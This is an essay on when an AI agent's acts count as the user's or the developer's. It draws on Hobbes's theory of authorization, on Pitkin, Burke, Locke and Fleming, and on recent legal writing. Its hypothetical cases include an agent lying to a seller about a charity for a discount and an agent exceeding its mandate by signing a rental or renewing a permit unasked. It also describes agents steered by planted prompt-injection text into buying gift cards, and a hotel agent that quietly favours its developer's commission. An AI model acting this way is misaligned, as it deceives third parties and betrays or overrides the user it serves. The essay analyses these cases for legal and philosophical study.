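# AI agents as authorized representatives: when their acts count as the user's or the developer's

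## The parties behind an AI agent and four questions about its acts

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task in several steps with little human supervision. People use AI agents to shop, book travel, write and run code, answer customers and clear out old files. Somebody sets the task but nobody chooses each step, and some steps have effects that outlast the task: money leaves an account, a rental contract starts to run, a folder disappears. Is a step like that the act of the person who set the task? Or is it the act of the company that offers the agent, or of the one that built the model? The problem is older than software. Employees, brokers, lawyers and ambassadors have long acted for other people, and the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an early account of when the person they act for has to own what they do. Lawyers have worked on the same problem under the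 name of agency, the body of rules about acting on another's behalf. (Whether software can be an "agent" in the lawyers' sense is an open question. In "AI agent" the word is the engineers' term.)

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can write a shopping list but cannot buy anything. Engineers add software that stores the goal and notes on earlier steps, and turns certain outputs into actions such as a web search, a click or a payment. The result of each action goes back to the model as text, the model produces the next step, and the loop runs until the task ends or something stops it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, sorts these additions into planning, memory and tool use. Kolt's examples of tool use include entering a user's credentials and carrying out a financial transaction, which matters a good deal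 for questions of authority.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which sets out the methods and findings of a survey of 30 AI agents at the end of 2025, characterises agents by four properties. They work with little oversight, pursue complex goals through subgoals, act directly on the world through tools, and cope with incomplete instructions. The gaps in the instructions cause most of the difficulty in deciding whose act it was. A vending machine also sells without supervision, but its owner settled every possible sale in advance. An AI agent uses a probabilistic model to plan during the task, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this makes its behaviour harder to predict than that of older rule-based software. A user who types a one-line instruction leaves many choices to the agent, and she may not learn what it chose until the confirmation email arrives.

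### Developer, deployer, user, third party

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues use a scheduling assistant to explain the usual roles. OpenAI trained the underlying model, so it is the *developer*, the party whose work broadly sets what the assistant can do. A second company builds the app. It designs the screen, supplies an email template for invitations and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer types anything. That company is a *deployer*. One party can fill more than one role, and OpenAI is also a deployer because it runs the model and connects it to tools. The customer who opens the app and asks for a meeting on Tuesday is the *user*. Whoever receives the invitation is a *third party*, someone outside the delegation who deals with the agent or is affected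 by its acts.

Whether an AI agent acts for its user depends on the product. The person or organization it acts for is called the *principal*. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions two mishaps. In one, a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. The agent was acting for the user, and the shop was the third party. In the other, an airline's chatbot offered a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The principal there was the airline, which had deployed the chatbot, and the passenger was the third party.

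The developer of an AI agent has no obvious counterpart in human delegation. A client who hires an estate agent does not have to reckon with whoever trained that agent, whereas *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the developer of an AI agent as a "third person in the room" who defines the scope of what the agent can do. There are often further parties. Most of the systems in the AI Agent Index ran on another company's model, usually from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, with more layers of software on top, and the Index concludes that no single entity bears clear responsibility. This seems right as a description of the supply chain, but it does not help a court, which must either hold someone liable or dismiss the claim.

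### Cause, attribution, blame and liability

Shavit and colleagues also imagine a user who does not live in Japan and asks her agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and she notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have made the agent ask before acting, the user could have done the purchasing herself, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others. Listing who could have prevented the purchase roughly identifies its causes, but it does not settle which party counts as having bought the ticket.

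Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" has several meanings. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies in which people turned AI agents against the agents' own owners, asks whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the act or the organization that deployed the agent. The answer may depend on the kind of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and separates causal responsibility, the duties that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Within moral responsibility, it distinguishes being the author of an event from deserving blame for it. For acts on someone else's behalf, a slightly different set of questions is more useful: what caused the act, whose act it is, who is to blame and who must pay.

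Suppose a company sends an employee to sign a contract for printer paper, and he signs it in the company's name. While driving back to the office, he glances at his phone and hits a pedestrian.

His hand caused the signature, but the contract is the company's. The company, not he, has to pay the supplier, even if the paper turns out to be overpriced. Nobody is to blame because nobody did anything wrong. In the accident, his driving caused the injury, the careless act was his, and so is the blame. But the pedestrian can claim compensation from the company as well as from him, because he was at work. If he had instead driven forty miles out of his way to see a friend and hit the pedestrian there, the cause, the act and the blame would be the same, but lawyers would say he was on a "frolic" of his own, and the company would owe nothing.

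Two judges drew the underlying distinction in the High Court of Australia's *CCIG Investments Pty Ltd v Schokman* (2023). When someone authorizes an act, they wrote, the law attributes the *act* to that person, as with the contract. When an employee does wrong in the course of employment, the law attributes the employee's *liability* to the employer, even if the employer never authorized the wrong. Courts had long called both "vicarious liability", which caused much confusion. A majority of the same court adopted the distinction a year later in *Bird v DP*, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 326* (2024). Australia, England and Canada all apply the employer's liability to an ordinary employee on an ordinary errand, but countries differ on how far similar liability extends beyond employees. Giliker (2025), in *Caging the Bird*, sees a radical split on this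 between Australia and the other two.

*Schokman* shows that an employer can help cause an injury without being liable for it. A resort required two employees to share a room. One came back drunk at night and, half conscious, urinated on the other, who suffered a cataplectic attack, a sudden loss of muscle control. The housing rule was among the causes, because without it the men would not have been in the same room. The High Court of Australia nevertheless found the employer not liable, because the shared room had provided only an opportunity for the accident. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, says that a person can also be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, while Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability. But Porter and colleagues count as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for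 the event. A company that sent the driver out easily meets that definition, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

Such a weak test also makes nearly everyone around an AI agent a cause of what it does, and people's intuitions don't clearly rank those causes. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user had asked for the hacking and the developer had ignored the results of its own security evaluations. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the developer. In another, the user had asked only for money and the developer had skipped the evaluations. Participants rated the developer slightly above the AI system. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the rankings deserve little weight. Still, it is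 striking that participants in the second version rated the developer about as highly as the AI system, even though the developer was further removed from the hacking.

After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. She had been negligent and pleaded guilty, but Porter and colleagues point to well-documented engineering failures for which Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge. They fear that the nearest human will often be blamed, and made to pay, for a whole system's failure. With an AI agent, that human is usually the user who started it. They argue that the agent itself cannot share responsibility, because it is not a legal person and, in their view, cannot choose to act otherwise.

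The remaining question is whose act it is. Lawyers call this *attribution*, meaning the rule or judgement by which an act counts as a particular person's. Companies have always depended on such rules. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co*, a 1995 appeal from New Zealand, Lord Hoffmann explained that a company can act only through somebody whose act counts as the company's under the rules of attribution. Attribution requires less than authorship in Porter and colleagues' moral sense, which requires that a person caused the event voluntarily and could have foreseen the consequences. The purchase of the printer paper can count as the company's act even though the company may have had no idea which clauses its employee would accept. For software, UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a United Nations template for national legislation, has one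 article on attributing the actions of automated systems and a separate one on their unexpected actions. Its drafters apparently did not expect a rule on attribution to resolve every case of unexpected action.

### Forty office chairs

A user wants to furnish an office. She tells her AI agent to order 40 office chairs for at most £4,000, delivered by Friday. One company built the model and another sells the agent as a service. She has saved a bank card in her account with that service, and the card's limit is well above £4,000. The sellers that the agent finds online are third parties. Her instruction could turn out in any of these ways:

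- Case A: the agent buys 40 chairs for £3,900.
- Case B: it finds 40 second-hand chairs and buys them for £3,000.
- Case C: it signs a 12-month furniture rental.
- Case D: it gets a discount by telling the seller, falsely, that the user runs a charity.
- Case E: someone has planted text on a seller's page, and the text makes the agent buy gift cards.

In case A the user never saw the seller or the chairs, though every figure matches what she typed. The figures also match in case B, and she had not said whether the chairs should be new. The rental in case C might cost less than £4,000 over the year, but she would owe money long after Friday. In case D she may receive the chairs she hoped for, and any loss falls on a seller who relied on a statement she never made. Case E is an example of *prompt injection*. The model takes in both the user's instruction and web pages as text, and it does not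 reliably distinguish the instruction from a sentence on a page that looks like one. The gift cards were the idea of whoever planted the text, and neither the user nor the two companies wanted them.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm, describes a case similar to Case C, in which a user asks an agent to arrange networking at Davos and it commits her to a five-figure sponsorship. Under the paper's approach, the main evidence in such disputes would be the interaction log, a complete timestamped record of the user's inputs, the agent's outputs, its use of tools and any approvals. Such a log could show in detail what led to the chair rental. It would be less decisive on whether the rental was the user's act, because the two sides would still disagree about what her sentence about 40 chairs permitted.

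### Why a saved card is not permission

What the sentence permitted is a matter of *authority*, a right to act for someone. The *mandate* is the task a principal has given, together with its limits, here including the number of chairs, the price ceiling and the deadline. Being able to do something does not give an agent authority to do it. A cleaner with a key to the flat is able to hold a party there, but the key doesn't give her permission. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent whose principal allows up to $100 for sending a document overnight and who spends $150. If the extra spending falls outside the agent's authority, the agent has to cover the $50. An AI agent has no money of its own to cover the difference, so when it exceeds its authority, the result is, if anything, more costly to the people around it.

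A password or a saved card works like the key. The user saved her card so that the agent could pay for things she wanted, but her bank set the card's limit, not her instruction. An agent can also have authority without the ability to act on it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that an authorized AI agent exercises an entitlement the user already has, as long as it stays within the scope she authorized. They object that many websites block such agents anyway, but concede that an agent that logs in with a valid password and does not identify itself looks exactly like a malicious bot to the website.

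The password doesn't show what its owner wanted done with it. The chair seller in case A and the gift-card seller in case E receive the same card number. Engineers can bring ability closer to the mandate, for instance with a card that declines any total above £4,000, but that card would still pay for £3,000 of gift cards.

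## Hobbes on actors, authors and owned actions

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", Thomas Hobbes worked out what a right to act for someone else involves and when a man must answer for what another did in his name. He wanted this account for his theory of the state, but it applies equally to a merchant and his broker.

*Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) points out that neither of Hobbes's earlier political works, from 1640 and 1642, has anything like this chapter. Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, traces the ideas it draws on to Roman law. The owner of a ship or shop could appoint a captain or manager, and in a number of circumstances he then had to stand by the appointee's acts as if they were his own.

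### Actor, author and the right to act

Hobbes begins with the Latin word *persona*, which meant an actor's disguise or mask and later came to mean anyone who speaks or acts for another, in court as well as on stage. He defines a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as those of another man or thing. He calls the first kind a *natural* person and the second a *feigned* or *artificial* one. ("Artificial" here does not refer to machines.) An attorney, for example, is an artificial person when he speaks for a client and a natural person when he speaks for himself. Hobbes quotes Cicero, who claimed to bear three persons at once: his own, his adversary's and the judge's.

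When someone else owns an artificial person's words and actions, Hobbes calls the representative the *actor* and the owner the *author*. An author in this sense need not have composed anything. For example, the company that needed printer paper is the author of the contract its employee signed.

Hobbes takes the idea of owning an action seriously, and explains it by comparing actions with goods. The right to possess a thing is *dominion*, and whoever has that right is the thing's owner. Likewise, the right to do an action is *authority*, and whoever has that right is the action's author. If a man lets a friend sell his horse for him, the sale belongs to the man, just as the horse did. The friend acts by authority, which Hobbes defines as acting "by commission, or license from him whose right it is".

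Nobody can therefore authorize an act he has no right to do himself. According to Skinner, Hobbes says this explicitly in *De Homine*, a Latin work of 1658. A user who has no right to use her neighbour's card cannot authorize an AI agent to pay with it, however clearly she instructs it.

The comparison with goods is limited because someone who sells a horse does not answer for what the buyer does with it, whereas an author must keep answering for the actor. Scholars disagree about how Hobbes gets this result. On Skinner's reading, the author transfers a right to the actor and so takes on a duty to own what the actor does and a duty not to interfere while he does it. Martell (2009), in *Hobbes on the Simulation of Collective Agency*, objects that a client who appoints a proxy need not owe the proxy anything. He reads authorization as a conditional declaration by the client, in effect, that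 if the proxy signs a promise in her name, the other side will have every right against her that her own signature would have given it. The obligation is then between the client and the other side, and the proxy is not a party to it.

Martell's reading seems better for ordinary errands. A user who presses "stop" while her AI agent is still comparing chairs does not wrong the agent. Skinner's reading fits Hobbes's sovereign, with whom the subjects must not interfere.

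In one of Hobbes's examples, a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the master did not act at all, because his servant acted for him. Skinner replies that Hobbes can accept this, since he needs to claim only that the master must take the consequences as if he had handed over the money himself. Martell likewise separates being responsible for an action from doing it. An author who owns an action, then, has the same debts and rights as if he had performed it.

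### Seven rules

Most of the consequences Hobbes draws concern covenants, which are binding agreements that leave something to be done.

1. When an actor makes a covenant by authority, it binds the author as if the author had made it himself.
2. It binds the author only as far as the commission goes.
3. Whoever makes a covenant with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so at his own peril.
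4. When the authority is feigned, the covenant binds the actor alone.
5. An author who gives authority "without stint", meaning without limit, owns everything the actor does in his name. An author who sets limits owns only what he commissioned.
6. When an actor does wrong at the author's command, the wrong is the author's, provided that an earlier covenant obliged the actor to obey.
7. A conditional author, or surety, undertakes to perform another's act or covenant if the other has not done so by a certain time.

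Under rules 1 and 2, much depends on how far the commission extends, and few commissions are complete. Hobbes addresses this problem in chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, which covers provinces, towns and trading companies. The head of such a body gets his powers from the sovereign in written letters, which must carry a seal and be open for people to read and check. But setting out every limit in writing is "not always easy, or perhaps possible", and the ordinary law decides whatever the letters leave out. If he goes beyond both the letters and the law, the act is his alone, because he then represents only himself. By this standard, a user who gives an AI agent a one-line instruction has put very few of the limits on its authority in writing.

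A single act can also fall only partly within a commission. Skinner imagines a servant whose master tells him to walk to a neighbour's house with a message, but who runs instead. He is going to the house for his master, but the running is apparently his own act. That could matter a good deal if he knocked somebody over on the way.

Under rule 3, the third party risks having no claim on the person he thought he was dealing with. If he asks to see the actor's authority and the actor cannot produce it, the covenant with the supposed author is void, and the third party is free of it too. If he knew from the start that he would get only the actor's word, the covenant stands, but his only claim is against the actor, who "maketh himself the author".

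Under rule 3, a stranger's ignorance counts against him, but Hobbes does not treat strangers this harshly everywhere. When a company of merchants borrows from an outsider through its assembly, he protects the lender by making each member liable for the whole debt, because a stranger "can take no notice of their private laws". The cases differ, since every merchant may sit in the assembly that borrows. But Hobbes's reason concerns what an outsider can be expected to know, so it would also apply to many people who deal with an actor.

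Rule 6 is the least attractive of the seven today. Hobbes reasons that an actor who has promised to obey would break his promise by refusing, and that breaking promises is itself against the law of nature, his name for the basic rules of conduct that make peace possible. He therefore assigns the whole wrong to whoever gave the order. Few people would now accept a bookkeeper's promise to obey his employer as an excuse for forging accounts. Rule 7 is more familiar. Hobbes has in mind people who guarantee a debt or promise that someone will appear before a judge.

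### Bridges, children and the need for a state

In the simplest case, the actor represents the same person who authorized him, but Hobbes saw that the two can differ. He thinks almost anything can be represented "by fiction": a rector can represent a church, a master a hospital, and an overseer a bridge. A bridge cannot appoint its overseer, so its owner has to. In Martell's version of the example, the overseer agrees in the bridge's name to buy new planks, and the owner makes sure the seller is paid. To the seller, it looks as though the bridge made a promise and kept it. The buying side therefore has three separate parties. The overseer is the actor, the bridge is what he represents, and the owner is the author.

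A guardian can likewise act for children and people who have lost their reason, with authority from whoever has the right to govern them. His wards do not author his actions, though Hobbes seems to allow that they may become authors later, if they gain or recover the use of reason and then judge those actions reasonable. He also includes the pagan gods, who held land and goods through state-appointed officers. Because a god that does not exist cannot authorize anyone, the officers' authority came from the state.

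According to Hobbes, none of this could happen before there was a government. A bridge needs an owner before anyone can appoint its overseer, and in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he argues that property exists only under a sovereign's laws, because without them everyone has a right to everything. For children, he gives the parallel reason that nobody has dominion over other persons outside a state. This seems to conflict with a view that Skinner reports from later in *Leviathan*, that a mother has dominion over her infant even where there is no state. The argument about bridges is stronger. If it is right, who may speak for a thing depends on local law, which a legislature can change.

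Hobbes also brings in the state to enforce agreements, and this reason applies to ordinary adults as well. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he writes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. A merchant may be the author of his broker's bargain under rule 1, but that is of little use to the other side if no court will make him pay.

### How subjects come to own what the sovereign does

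The same chapter applies the theory to government itself. Hobbes argues that without a government, people have good reason to fear each other, and mere promises to keep the peace do not help. His solution is for everyone to agree with everyone else on one man, or one assembly, as their common representative. It is as if each person said to every other, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself" to this man, on condition that the other does the same. In Hobbes's view, it takes a single representative to turn a large number of individuals into a "people" that can act.

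The subjects make the agreement with one another. The sovereign is not a party to it, so he has no promise to break. Hobbes concludes in chapter 18 that every subject is the author of everything the sovereign does. A subject who complains that the sovereign has injured him is therefore accusing himself, and nobody can do himself an injury. If he tries to depose the sovereign and dies for it, he is the author of his own punishment. The same applies to those who voted for somebody else, because they tacitly agreed to accept the majority's choice when they joined the assembly. Hobbes admits that a sovereign can act wickedly, which he calls iniquity, but denies that this is an injustice to the subjects.

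All of this depends on the unlimited authority in rule 5. Hobbes hints at a limit in chapter 17, where the subjects own what the sovereign does in matters of "the common peace and safety". But he then makes the sovereign the judge of what peace requires, and a limit does little to restrict an actor who has the final say on what it means. Similarly, an AI agent told to "buy whatever the office needs" would have nearly unlimited authority if its own view of the office's needs were final.

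According to Skinner, Hobbes was answering Henry Parker, who wrote for Parliament in 1642 that the people set up the king's authority by consent and could therefore take it back. Hobbes accepted that authority comes from consent but tried to show that consent, properly understood, rules out resistance. The argument is clever, but it requires subjects who have given up everything to someone they cannot dismiss, and it is hard to believe that any population has done that. Fleming, in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, drops this part of Hobbes for a similar reason but keeps the account of representation for his own theory of state responsibility. The claim is somewhat less strange for companies, because shareholders at least chose to buy their shares and can usually sell them. *Who speaks for the corporation?* (2024) argues that shareholders who authorize an assembly to act in their interests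 form one corporate person, and that they are ultimately responsible for whatever their representatives do in its name.

Subjects keep some liberties, which Hobbes sets out in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*. A man may disobey an order to kill or maim himself, to go without food or medicine, or not to resist an attacker. He need not confess to a crime unless he is assured of a pardon. If the sovereign orders him to fight, he may in many cases send an able substitute, unless he has enlisted. He may sue the sovereign over a debt under an existing law. His obligation to the sovereign lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect him.

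Hobbes gives two arguments for the liberty to disobey an order to kill oneself. The first is that no covenant can give away the right to defend one's own body, so the subject still has it. The second is that authorizing the sovereign with the words "kill me, or my fellow, if you please" is not promising to do the killing. Someone who owns his representative's acts has not thereby agreed to do whatever his representative tells him. A condemned man may therefore fight off the executioner, even though the execution does him no injury. Similarly, Hobbes says that when King David had Uriah killed in the biblical story, he wronged God but not Uriah, because Uriah himself had given David the right to do what he pleased. These liberties limit what a subject has to do, but they hardly change which of the sovereign's acts he has to own.

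### What Hobbes meant by "person"

In chapter 16, Hobbes uses "artificial person" for the representative, such as an attorney in court. Elsewhere he uses it for the one represented, which has led to a long dispute, mainly about what kind of person the state is.

Skinner thinks Hobbes noticed the muddle and corrected it. *De Homine* defines a person as someone to whom people attribute words and actions, whether his own or another's, so the artificial person is the client, not the attorney. The state fits this definition well. It can act only through a sovereign and cannot authorize one itself, so Skinner groups it with the bridge and the hospital as a "purely artificial person". He denies that the state is fictitious, because a law the sovereign makes really is the state's, whereas an audience attributes a player's words to Agamemnon only in make-believe.

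The political theorist David Runciman interpreted the fiction differently. On his reading, Hobbes attributes an act "truly" when the represented party gave the authority itself, and "by fiction" when it could not. The state could not, so it is a person by fiction, though one that exists in the real world. Skinner later accepted this view. But both ways of grouping the state with the bridge conflict with the same passage of chapter 16. Hobbes says there that nobody can represent such things before there is a government, so a state of that kind would have to exist already to get its first representative. *Leviathan Inc* (2021) also rejects the fiction reading, based on how Hobbes's use of "person" changed over the years.

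Fleming thinks interpreters should accept that Hobbes uses "person" inconsistently throughout his political works. When a lawyer represents a client, the person is the lawyer under the definition in chapter 16 and the client under the one in chapter 42. *The two faces of personhood* makes the same point with an estate agent and her client. On Fleming's reading, the state is a person only in the sense of the party represented. It is a character, and the sovereign is the actor who plays it.

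Martell prefers the definition in chapter 16 but thinks the choice has no important consequences. He is right about the seven rules, which don't need the word "person". Applying them requires knowing who acted, in whose name, and by whose authority. Fleming's distinction is still useful for AI, because "could software be a person?" combines the question of whether software can act for somebody with the question of whether somebody can act for software. Hobbes would answer yes to the second, since he allows somebody to act for a bridge.

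### The forty chairs under Hobbes's rules

In case A the AI agent bought the user's 40 chairs for £3,900. She has the right to spend her own money, so she can be an author. Her instruction is the commission, and the purchase stays within it. By rules 1 and 2 the contract binds her as if she had placed the order herself, so she owes the £3,900 and the seller owes her the chairs. She didn't specify a colour, so she would have a hard time disowning the purchase on the ground that the chairs are grey. The seller never checked the agent's authority. Rule 3 puts that risk on him, but he loses nothing because the authority was real. The developer built the model but is not the author, because it didn't commission the purchase and had no right to spend the user's money.

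The result in case A is sensible, but nothing goes wrong in that case. Some of the rules assume that the actor can make promises and pay what he owes, as Hobbes's actor can. Rule 4 makes the actor liable to the third party when his authority is feigned, but a seller who could turn only to an AI agent with no money would collect nothing. Under rule 6, a wrong belongs to the author only if a covenant obliged the actor to obey. A developer can train a model to follow instructions, but training is not a promise, and on Hobbes's reasoning refusal is wrong because the actor promised to obey.

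AI agents also differ from the things in chapter 16, which are always the ones represented. An overseer represents the bridge, a master represents the hospital, and every actor among Hobbes's earthly examples is a human being or an assembly of them. Hobbes gives no example of a thing as the actor, which is the role an AI agent takes.

How much this matters depends on what authorization is. If it transfers a right to the actor, as Skinner holds, the actor must be able to have rights. With Martell's conditional declaration, the user could declare that whatever the software agrees to within her limits will bind her as her own signature would, and the software would not have to promise anything or hold any right. Rules 1, 2 and 5 could then remain unchanged. But the owner of a vending machine could make the same declaration about its sales, and nobody thinks of the machine as his representative.

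## Representation after Hobbes: what authorization leaves out

If a vending machine can bind its owner without representing him, representation seems to require more than authority. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the usual starting point for later writers on the subject, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin tried to work out what else it requires.

Two imaginary AI agents make it easier to compare her answer with its rivals. A user tells a *hotel agent* to book a decent room in central Lisbon for at most £150 a night. It finds a good room for £110 but books a very similar one for £148, because the agent's developer earns a commission on that one and has tuned the agent to meet sales targets. The same user has asked a *permit agent* only to sort her email. It finds a reminder that her parking permit expires at midnight and renews the permit for £60 with the card saved in her browser.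 She is pleased, because she would otherwise have got a fine.

Under Hobbes's rules, how well either agent served the user does not affect whether she owns its act. She owns the booking because it is within the commission, but not the renewal, because she never authorized it.

### Between appointment and dismissal

Pitkin calls accounts like Hobbes's *formalistic* because they define representation by a formal arrangement. For Hobbes, that arrangement is the initial grant of authority to the representative. Pitkin compares this authority to a black box. The grant fixes the walls, and the representative can do as he pleases inside them. Other theorists define a representative as someone who will later have to answer to the people he represents, for instance at the next election. Pitkin thought that both groups had missed what happens in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political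 Representation* quotes her as saying that such a theorist allows "no limits on, or standards for, the conduct of a representative". This is slightly unfair to Hobbes, who does let an author set limits on what a representative may do, though these don't provide a standard for how well he does it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Mansbridge doubts that the threat of dismissal, which might supply that standard indirectly, often works. She distinguishes accountability through punishment from accountability through explanation. She advises principals to put their effort into choosing an agent who already has his own reasons to do what they want, and then to expect explanations from him. Punishment is weak in the hotel agent's case because the user would have to learn about the £110 room before she could cancel her subscription over it, and the confirmation email doesn't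 mention the room. Choosing well is not much easier for her, since the agent's maker has little reason to advertise the sales targets.

Pitkin bases her own standard on the idea of *acting for* someone. She argues that representing people means acting in their interest and being responsive to them. The representative must use some judgement of his own instead of just carrying messages, and he must act for people who are capable of judgement themselves, rather than people he merely looks after. He should rarely go against their wishes, and when he does, he owes them a good explanation in terms of their own interest.

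The hotel agent fails this test, because any honest explanation of the £148 room would have to mention the interest of the agent's maker. The permit agent serves the user's interest well but is less responsive to her, treating her a little like a child with a guardian. It would have come closer to acting for her in Pitkin's sense if it had messaged her at nine o'clock and renewed the permit only when midnight approached without a reply.

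The user's satisfaction with the result is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that if elected politicians shape what their voters want, those wants cannot be an independent benchmark for judging them. Similarly, a hotel agent that shows its user three rooms and labels the £148 one "best value" may well leave her satisfied, but it may also have shaped her preference. Pitkin's standard is less vulnerable to this problem than a simple satisfaction score, because it refers to the user's interest as well as her wishes.

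Whether an agent served its user well does not settle who owns the act. If good service made a booking the user's, a hotel would have to check for cheaper rooms nearby before it could rely on the reservation. Any program with her card number could also spend her money without her permission, provided it spent the money well. Pitkin did not propose such a test. She treated authorization as one of several partial views of representation, and it seems to be the one that matters for the narrower question of who is bound.

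Andrew Rehfeld has a more permissive theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes: a person is a representative if the relevant audience accepts him as one. This explains why a dictator's ambassador counts as a representative, since other governments receive him although nobody voted for the dictator. It would also make the permit agent a representative, because the council's website accepted the payment in the user's name. But the website would have accepted it from anyone who had her password, including a thief. If the audience cannot tell her agent from a thief, its acceptance is not a good reason to hold her to the act.

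### Instructions or judgement

Pitkin's demand for both judgement and responsiveness is her answer to an old dispute over whether members of parliament must follow their voters' instructions. In November 1774 Bristol elected Henry Cruger, who favoured letting voters give their members binding instructions, and Edmund Burke, who rejected the idea in his victory speech. Burke told the voters that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. His first main argument was that making law requires hearing the case on each side, and instructions let people three hundred miles from the debate decide before it has begun. His second was that a member represents the whole nation, since Parliament is a deliberative assembly and not a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests. Burke went on to support freer trade with Ireland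 and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in Bristol, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election when he saw that he would lose his seat.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau put the opposing case in his advice on the government of Poland, written in the early 1770s. He thought that representatives, unlike a whole people, are hard to deceive but easy to corrupt. He therefore wanted them to follow their instructions exactly and to account strictly for their conduct afterwards. A plainer democratic argument is that voters have chosen a ruler if their representative may overrule them on everything.

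Lyon, in *Acknowledging & Engaging Agency*, takes from Pitkin the point that each position fails at its extreme, because one party controls the other completely and turns it into an object. Representing voters requires both acting and doing so on their behalf, which rules out a member who only passes on votes as well as one who ignores his voters. That seems right, but it leaves open the very wide range of cases between these extremes.

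Burke's argument that representatives should decide because they hear the debate applies fairly well to AI agents, since the hotel agent has read the hotels' pages and its user has not. His point about the three hundred miles between representatives and voters does not apply, because the agent can put a question to its user in seconds. Nor does his argument about serving the whole nation, because the only other interest the hotel agent serves is its maker's. Serving that interest is the corruption Rousseau feared. AI agents, unlike his deputies, are also easy to deceive. His remedy of binding instructions would not have detected the corruption, because the agent followed its instructions exactly and the £148 price was under the £150 limit. How much discretion a task allows is a separate problem, and even a careful answer would leave the agent some room to act on a bad motive.

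The dispute affects ownership only if breaking an instruction cancels the act, which it does not always do. In 2016, several members of the Electoral College, the body that formally chooses the US president, broke their pledges to support the candidate who had won their state. Three in Washington State voted for Colin Powell. The state fined them $1,000 each but counted their votes. In Colorado, an elector voted for John Kasich, and the state discarded his vote and replaced him with an elector who kept the pledge. The US Supreme Court upheld both states' rules in 2020, in *Chiafalo v Washington* and a companion case. Washington treated the pledge as a duty the elector owed, so a vote that broke it was wrongful but valid, whereas Colorado treated it as a limit on the elector's authority. A user's instruction to an AI agent, such as "nothing on the ground floor, please", can work either way,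 and users rarely say which they mean.

### Locke's trust

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) describes a different kind of limit, set by the purpose of the power. Locke thought that rulers hold their power as trustees. The people hand it over to have their lives, liberties and property protected, and that purpose limits the power even where nobody has written the limit down. Rulers who manifestly neglect or oppose the purpose forfeit the trust, and the power goes back to the people. In one of Locke's examples, a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but cannot order him to hand over a penny, because taking the soldier's money does not serve the purpose of military command.

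Hobbes makes the sovereign the judge of what peace requires. Locke answers that "the people shall be judge", because whoever appoints a deputy must still be able to discard him when he fails in his trust.

The hotel agent kept to the price ceiling but broke Locke's limit. The user gave it the power to book so that she would have somewhere to sleep, and it used that power to earn money for its maker. She, rather than the agent or its maker, would be the final judge of whether it had broken the limit. The permit agent commits no breach, but only because she never entrusted it with her parking.

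Unlike Pitkin, Locke connects misconduct with ownership. He writes that a chief magistrate who follows his private will instead of the law stops representing the commonwealth and becomes "a single private person without power". Taken literally, this would mean that the Lisbon booking was never the user's, and the hotel would lose a guest over a commission arrangement that its desk clerk may know nothing about. Locke himself was more cautious, writing of manifest breaches and expecting people to tolerate many mistakes before they removed a government. It is probably better to apply the forfeiture only to the agent's future acts. The user can take away the agent's authority and perhaps demand the extra £38 a night from its developer, but the booking is still hers.

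### Fleming's three relations

Sean Fleming's theory of state responsibility combines Hobbes's account of who acts for whom with a limited authority closer to Locke's. Fleming describes three relations: subjects authorize a government, the government acts in the name of the state, and the state passes the benefits and burdens, such as protection and taxes, back to its subjects. He thinks the usual picture of political representation, which includes only voters and the politicians who act in their name, leaves out the state.

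The idea of the state serves to explain how obligations outlast individual people. *Leviathan on a Leash* (Fleming, 2020) uses Greece's debts as an example. The ministers who borrowed the money do not repay it with their own money or take the debt with them when they leave office. Individual Greeks do not owe it either, since the total does not shrink whenever one of them dies.

Hobbes wanted authorization to be unanimous, unlimited and irrevocable. Fleming's *Reply to Critics* makes it partial, temporary and conditional. It is partial because some people always refuse to authorize the government and others, such as young children, cannot. It is temporary because governments face elections and the people who authorized them die, and conditional because people can change their minds. The threshold is still low, since a government needs only a substantial number of subjects who accept it as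 legitimate. Fleming thinks Argentina's last military regime probably met it, which would make the regime's atrocities Argentina's. He argues that if only decent governments could act for a state, no state would ever be responsible for an atrocity. Pitkin complained that authorization sets no standard of conduct, but that is an advantage for Fleming's purpose of holding states responsible.

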